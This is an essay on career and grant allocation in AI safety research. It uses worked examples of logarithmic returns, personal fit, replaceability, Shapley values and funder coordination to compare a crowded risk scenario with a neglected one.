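A reasonable defence is that people already correct for crowding informally. A researcher who has seen a dozen similar papers may lose interest in writing another without calculating a marginal value. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mostly left AI takeover to others for much the same reason. Open Philanthropy's call similarly asks for ways of finding what a model represents internally, "with a focus on diversifying beyond sparse autoencoders", the method most researchers were studying. Coefficient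 Giving's technical team also looks for neglected projects as part of its ordinary work.

The defence is more convincing for methods than for scenarios. A grantmaker who reads 50 proposals about the same technique will notice that it's crowded. Nobody gets as obvious a sign that a scenario is crowded, because the people working on it use many methods and may not mention the scenario. Informal corrections could also be much too small. Somebody who feels that A is "a bit crowded" might mark it down by a third, when the headcounts in the example imply a factor of ten. Most of the evidence for the defence also describes what people intend to do, and people who intend to favour neglected work may not do it much.

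Better data could help distinguish the two explanations. For careers, a training programme could ask applicants to rate each scenario's importance, estimate how many people work on it, and say which one they would choose. Someone who rates scenario A four times as important as another, guesses that it has ten times as many people, and still picks A either expects returns to diminish slowly, has another reason, such as personal fit, or has left the correction out. The survey would therefore also have to ask applicants about their reasons.

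The programme could then show the best available headcounts to a randomly chosen half of the applicants. If they switched scenarios more often than the others, missing information would be part of the problem. If they wanted to switch but couldn't find a place, the shortage would be in jobs and mentors. To look for cascades, the programme could ask applicants for their opinions before they heard those of their mentors and fellow applicants. If these private opinions varied much more than the applicants' eventual choices, that would suggest copying, although a shortage of places could produce the same pattern.

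For grants, the best evidence would be the weakest project that a funder accepted in each scenario. Suppose evaluators rate how much each proposal would get done per person, without considering importance or crowding. Three ways of choosing then lead to three different standards in the example:

| How the funder chooses | Minimum rating for A compared with B |
|---|---|
| By rating alone | The same |
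| By rating and importance | A quarter as high |
| By rating, importance and headcount | 2.5 times as high |

A funder that corrects for crowding should therefore reject some proposals on A that are better than some it accepts on B. A funder that goes by importance should do the reverse. The comparison works only if the ratings don't already account for crowding and the funder has estimates of importance and headcount for each scenario. The funder already has the rest of the data in its files of accepted and rejected proposals.

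## When joining a crowded scenario is still right

An average newcomer adds 2.5 times as much on scenario B as on scenario A, if nobody else would have taken their place. But A can be the better choice, even with 400 people already there and only 40 on B, if the newcomer is far better at the work A needs or if somebody else would have filled the job on B.

### Personal fit

80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* defines fit as a person's long-term productivity in a job divided by the average productivity of the people likely to take it. Multiplying fit by the job's average impact gives that person's impact. Someone with a fit of 1.5 on A and 0.5 on B would add 1.5 × 0.0144 = 0.0216 on A and 0.5 × 0.0361 = 0.0180 on B, so they should join A. The same is true of anyone more than 2.5 times as productive on A as on B.

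Differences that large between people are common. *Personal fit* quotes a study of expert performance in which the most prolific 10% of workers in a field produce about half of contributions, and the least productive half produce 15%. The 40% in between produce the remaining 35%, so someone in this middle group produces on average about 2.9 times as much as someone in the bottom half. A researcher who would be in the middle group on A and the bottom half on B should therefore join A.

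But these figures measure differences between people in the same field, and a newcomer needs to compare their own likely performance in two fields. Much of what makes somebody productive, such as persistence or clear writing, helps with both scenarios. People also predict performance badly. According to *Personal fit*, even the best predictors correlate with job performance at only about 0.5 to 0.65.

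Suppose one standard deviation of ability triples a person's output, which roughly fits the study's figures, and someone is assessed as one standard deviation above average on A and average on B. Taken at face value, the assessment implies that they would be three times as productive on A. With a correlation of 0.5 to 0.65, the expected ratio falls to between 3^0.5 and 3^0.65, or 1.7 to 2.0. That is below the 2.5 needed to favor A, so they should still join B. The assessed ratio would have to be about 4 to 6 for the expected ratio to reach 2.5.

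A ratio of that size is most believable when the two scenarios need different training. An economist with no background in machine learning may be nearly useless at finding hidden objectives in a language model. Retraining also takes time that the person could have spent working. If someone can start on A today but needs three years of training for B, and dangerous AI arrives in five years, they can spend five years working on A or two on B. Since 5 × 0.0144 ≈ 2 × 0.0361, B's advantage disappears.

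Somebody who would do the same job on either scenario, such as building software for experiments, has much less reason to expect a big difference in fit, because most of the fit carries over with the role. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on the importance of personal fit*, Karnofsky advises working out early which roles suit you, because changing roles later is harder than changing causes.

People can also test their fit before committing. 80,000 Hours suggests starting with an hour or two of reading, then talking to people in the area, then doing a project of one to four weeks. Someone who has only worked on A should try B this way before concluding that they are much better at A.

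### Who would have taken the job otherwise

Taking a post that another applicant would have filled adds only the difference between what the two people would achieve, an effect called replaceability. In its early days, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that replaceability typically brings a person's direct impact close to zero. It withdrew that claim in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) and apologised for possibly discouraging people from taking good jobs. Employers often can't find anyone else suitable, and when they can, their first choice may be much better than their second.

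How much better is disputed. In one forum discussion, a commenter cited survey data suggesting that the gap is about a third of the value of the post, and thought the real gap was considerably smaller. An experienced recruiter has written that it's often large, and that the top candidate might have twice the impact. With a gap of one third, the figures for an average researcher look like this:

| Would a runner-up fill the post? | Joining A adds | Joining B adds |
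|---|---|---|
| Neither post | 0.0144 | 0.0361 |
| Both posts | 0.0048 | 0.0120 |
| Only the post on A | 0.0048 | 0.0361 |
| Only the post on B | 0.0144 | 0.0120 |

If both posts have equally good runners-up, replaceability reduces both figures by the same proportion, and B's remains higher. Replaceability changes the decision only when one post is harder to fill. An organisation working on A that has searched for months without finding a suitable person may need a newcomer more than a team working on B that has a good second candidate.

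Having many applicants doesn't guarantee that the runner-up is nearly as good as the top candidate. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated applicant pools of different sizes. When ability followed a bell curve, the gap between the top two candidates shrank to about 0.3 standard deviations as more people applied. When ability followed a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are far better than everyone else, the gap grew. But under that distribution, the gap between the tenth and eleventh candidates was only a twentieth of that between the top two. So someone who narrowly gets one of ten places at a large organisation working on A is probably quite replaceable, even if the best person there isn't. Which distribution fits AI safety research is unknown, and 80,000 Hours was highly unsure whether its analysis holds in practice.

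Taking a post also frees the runner-up to do something else. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together*, a guide to coordination, takes the value of the post, subtracts what would have happened anyway, and adds what the displaced person does instead. If the runner-up for a post on A starts a new project on B, taking the post on A indirectly helps B. When jobs are scarce, the runner-up may instead displace someone else, and so on until someone leaves the field. If all the posts are equally valuable, the newcomer's total effect is then the difference between the newcomer and the person who leaves, which can be much bigger than the difference between the newcomer and the runner-up.

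Creating new posts usually adds more than filling existing ones. Suppose a newcomer starts a team of five on B with four people who wouldn't otherwise have worked in AI safety. B grows from 40 to 45 researchers, which adds 0.170, nearly five times as much as one extra person. If the four came from A instead, A would lose 0.058, and the net gain would be 0.112.

A similar team on A, with four people from outside the field, would add 0.072. That's twice what one more person adds on B, so someone who could start a team on A but only join one on B should choose A. The same is true of a senior researcher who could supervise four people on A who would otherwise find no mentor. In each case, one would have to subtract the value of anything else the team's money might have paid for.

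### When everyone gets the same advice

Moving 48 people from A to B makes one more person equally valuable in either scenario. But suppose 200 people read that B is neglected and all move. A then has 200 researchers and B has 240, and one more person adds 4.8 times as much on A as on B. Total value falls from 39.9 to 38.5, a loss about 3.5 times as large as the gain from moving only 48. The field ends up worse off than before if 115 or more people move.

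Publishing headcounts would help, but everybody would see the same figures and might react at once. If 200 people were considering a move and knew how many they were, each could move with a probability of 24%. Between 36 and 60 would usually move. Even at the ends of that range, an extra person would add only about 1.2 times as much in one scenario as in the other. Few people would choose a career at random, but differences in fit, location and job offers may have a similar effect.

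Overshooting would also stop if people decided one after another and could see earlier decisions, but many decide long before their names appear on a team page. A public list of people who intend to move would be more useful than a count of current staff. People could add their names before resigning or starting a course.

Neither remedy determines which 48 people should go. The best people to send would be those who lose least by leaving A and gain most by joining B. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* illustrates this with two people and two jobs that need one person each. Carlie would produce 2 in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave would produce 1 in research or 4 in outreach. Dave should do the research, even though Carlie is better at it and he would produce more in outreach, because this arrangement produces 1 + 7 = 8 in total, while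 the reverse produces 2 + 4 = 6.

Ratios would give the wrong answer here. Dave is four times as good at outreach as at research and Carlie is only 3.5 times as good, but keeping Carlie out of outreach lowers output by 5, while keeping Dave out lowers it by 3. When the number of posts is fixed, the difference in output matters. The ratio of 2.5 is the right test for someone who can join either scenario without taking up a limited post.

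Individuals rarely know enough about one another to sort themselves this well. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) models a comparable problem, in which firms choose whom to interview. A firm may interview the best tenth and the third-best tenth of applicants but skip the second-best, to avoid competition. Firms hire more applicants in total when they anticipate each other's choices than when they choose naively, and more still when someone allocates the interviews centrally. This is only an analogy, since researchers aren't competing firms, but it suggests that thinking about other people's choices helps and that a coordinator would still be useful.

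A funder can act as that coordinator by setting a target for each area and stopping its funding for new people there once the target is met. 80,000 Hours sketches such a plan for the effective altruism community, with about 40% of people in the most effective area and 23% in the next one or two, but warns that these shares could easily change by 10 points or more. In the example, B's best share is 20%, and setting it at 10% or 30% would lose less than 1% of the total value, so even a rough target would prevent most of the damage from 200 people moving at once. However, a target only limits people who need that funder's money, so company staff could still overshoot it.

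### Counterfactual impact and Shapley values

Calculating who deserves credit can look like another way to coordinate. A person's counterfactual impact is the total value with them minus the total without them. Their Shapley value is the average value they add across every order in which the group could have formed. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) argues that people in a community would do better to maximise the Shapley value than counterfactual impact.

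The two measures give very different figures for the researchers in the example, if they are all equally productive:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact of each researcher | 0.0144 | 0.0365 |
| Shapley value of each researcher | 0.086 | 0.133 |
| Sum of counterfactual impacts | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| Sum of Shapley values (total value) | 34.6 | 5.3 |

Shapley values always add up to the total. Counterfactual impacts add up to only a sixth of the total for A, because 399 researchers would achieve almost as much as 400. They can also add up to more than the total, as in one of Sempere's examples. Twenty people can either do a joint project worth 100, which fails if anyone is missing, or do separate projects worth 10 each. Each person's counterfactual impact on the joint project is 100, so they might all choose it, even though the separate projects would be worth 200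 in total. Each person's Shapley value is 5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so Shapley values favour the separate projects.

*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* makes a related complaint, that the way effective altruists use counterfactuals in practice creates a bias against cooperation. But the twenty people go wrong only if each expects the other nineteen to choose the joint project. If the others have chosen separate projects, joining the joint one adds nothing, and counterfactual reasoning gives the right answer. If they have committed to the joint project, joining is also right, because one person's absence would waste nineteen people's work. The twenty need a chance to agree on a plan before anyone commits.

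Shapley values can also give credit for work that adds nothing. Sempere considers an organisation with one post worth 100 and three equally qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. The organisation's Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is 8.33. These values sensibly reflect that creating the post mattered most, as do the counterfactual impacts, which are 100 for the organisation and zero for each applicant. But a fourth applicant would have a Shapley value of 5, even though the organisation would gain nothing from another application.

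The same problem arises with A and B. When researchers are equally productive, each one's Shapley value is the average value per person, so if they followed it, slightly too many would work on A, as happens when people seek an equal share. This contradicts Sempere's informal argument that total value is highest when everyone maximises their Shapley value per dollar spent.

Both measures still require an estimate of marginal value. The counterfactual impact of joining B is that marginal value. A Shapley value requires estimates for groups of every size, and the newcomer still has to pick out the effect of going from 40 researchers to 41.

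### Grants that change the crowding

A big grant uses up some of the opportunity it responds to. This table compares the value of adding people new to the field to just one of the scenarios:

| New people | All on B | All on A | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.014 | 2.5 times |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 2.3 times |
| 60 | 1.32 | 0.81 | 1.6 times |
| 200 | 2.58 | 2.34 | 1.1 times |
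| 400 | 3.46 | 4.00 | 0.9 times |

Adding 60 people gains log₂(100/40) = 1.32 on B and 4 × log₂(460/400) = 0.81 on A. Once those 60 have joined B, the next person would add the same value to either scenario, so the funder should stop favouring B. With money for 200 people, the funder would do best to put 88 on B and 112 on A, for a total gain of 3.10.

These gains assume that the grant brings in new people. If all 60 come from A, the loss there is 0.94 and the net gain is 0.38, less than a third of what the funder might have expected. A's headcount also drops to 340, so one more person now adds slightly more on A than on B. A funder could find out how likely the hires are to come from A by asking applicants whom they plan to hire.

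Two funders may also respond to the same gap. If each pays for 60 people on B, B ends up with 160 people, and the second grant adds 0.68 when it could have added 0.81 on A. 80,000 Hours recommends that interested donors divide a funding gap in proportion to their annual giving. Under that rule, if one funder gives three times as much as the other, it would pay for 45 of the 60 people and the smaller funder would pay for 15.

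When grants depend on each other, a funder should compare their combined cost with their combined gain. 80,000 Hours imagines two organisations that together raise $10, where neither could have raised anything alone. Each needs $6, so each looks worth funding when judged separately, but a donor who funds both spends $12 to raise $10. The same could happen if B needed one grant for a mentoring programme and another for the researchers it trains.

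### A procedure for a researcher

Take someone who is average on B but 1.5 times as productive on A.

1. Pick two or three openings that you could realistically take. Divide each scenario's importance by the number of people you expect there when you start, including others who are following the same advice. This assumes logarithmic returns. In the example, B leads by 2.5 to 1. Importance is nearly always a guess, and future headcount usually is too.
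2. Multiply by how productive you would be in each opening. B's lead falls to 1.7 to 1. Your productivity on the scenario you know less well is a guess until you have tried the work.
3. Ask each employer what they would do if you said no, and subtract what the runner-up would achieve. If A's post would stay empty and B's runner-up would do two thirds as much as you, A now leads by 1.8 to 1. Employers can say whether they have a second candidate, but how good that person would be is a guess.
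4. Add what the runner-up would do instead. If B's runner-up would go and work on A, and would do two thirds as much as an average researcher there, the two options are exactly equal. You will usually have to guess where that person would go.
5. If the options are still close, spend a few weeks on a small project for each and choose the one that suits you better. Karnofsky considers fit easier to judge than immediate impact. How well a few weeks predict several years is also a guess.

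### A procedure for a funder

1. Count the people working on each scenario, and add those whom other funders have agreed to pay but who haven't started. Other funders' plans are a guess unless they share them.
2. Estimate the total value of each scenario with and without the whole grant, using a returns curve. Importance and the shape of the curve are both guesses, so try at least one curve on which returns diminish more slowly.
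3. Subtract what the new staff, and any money that other funders would have given them, would have achieved elsewhere. Where the staff will come from is usually a guess.
4. Set the headcount at which you will stop favouring the scenario, and tell applicants and other funders. In the example this is 100 people on B, as long as A stays at 400. How much A will grow in the meantime is a guess.
5. Count again before renewing the grant, and compare the weakest proposals you accepted in each scenario. How much of the growth would have happened without your money is a guess, but rejected applicants can at least tell you whether they found funding elsewhere.
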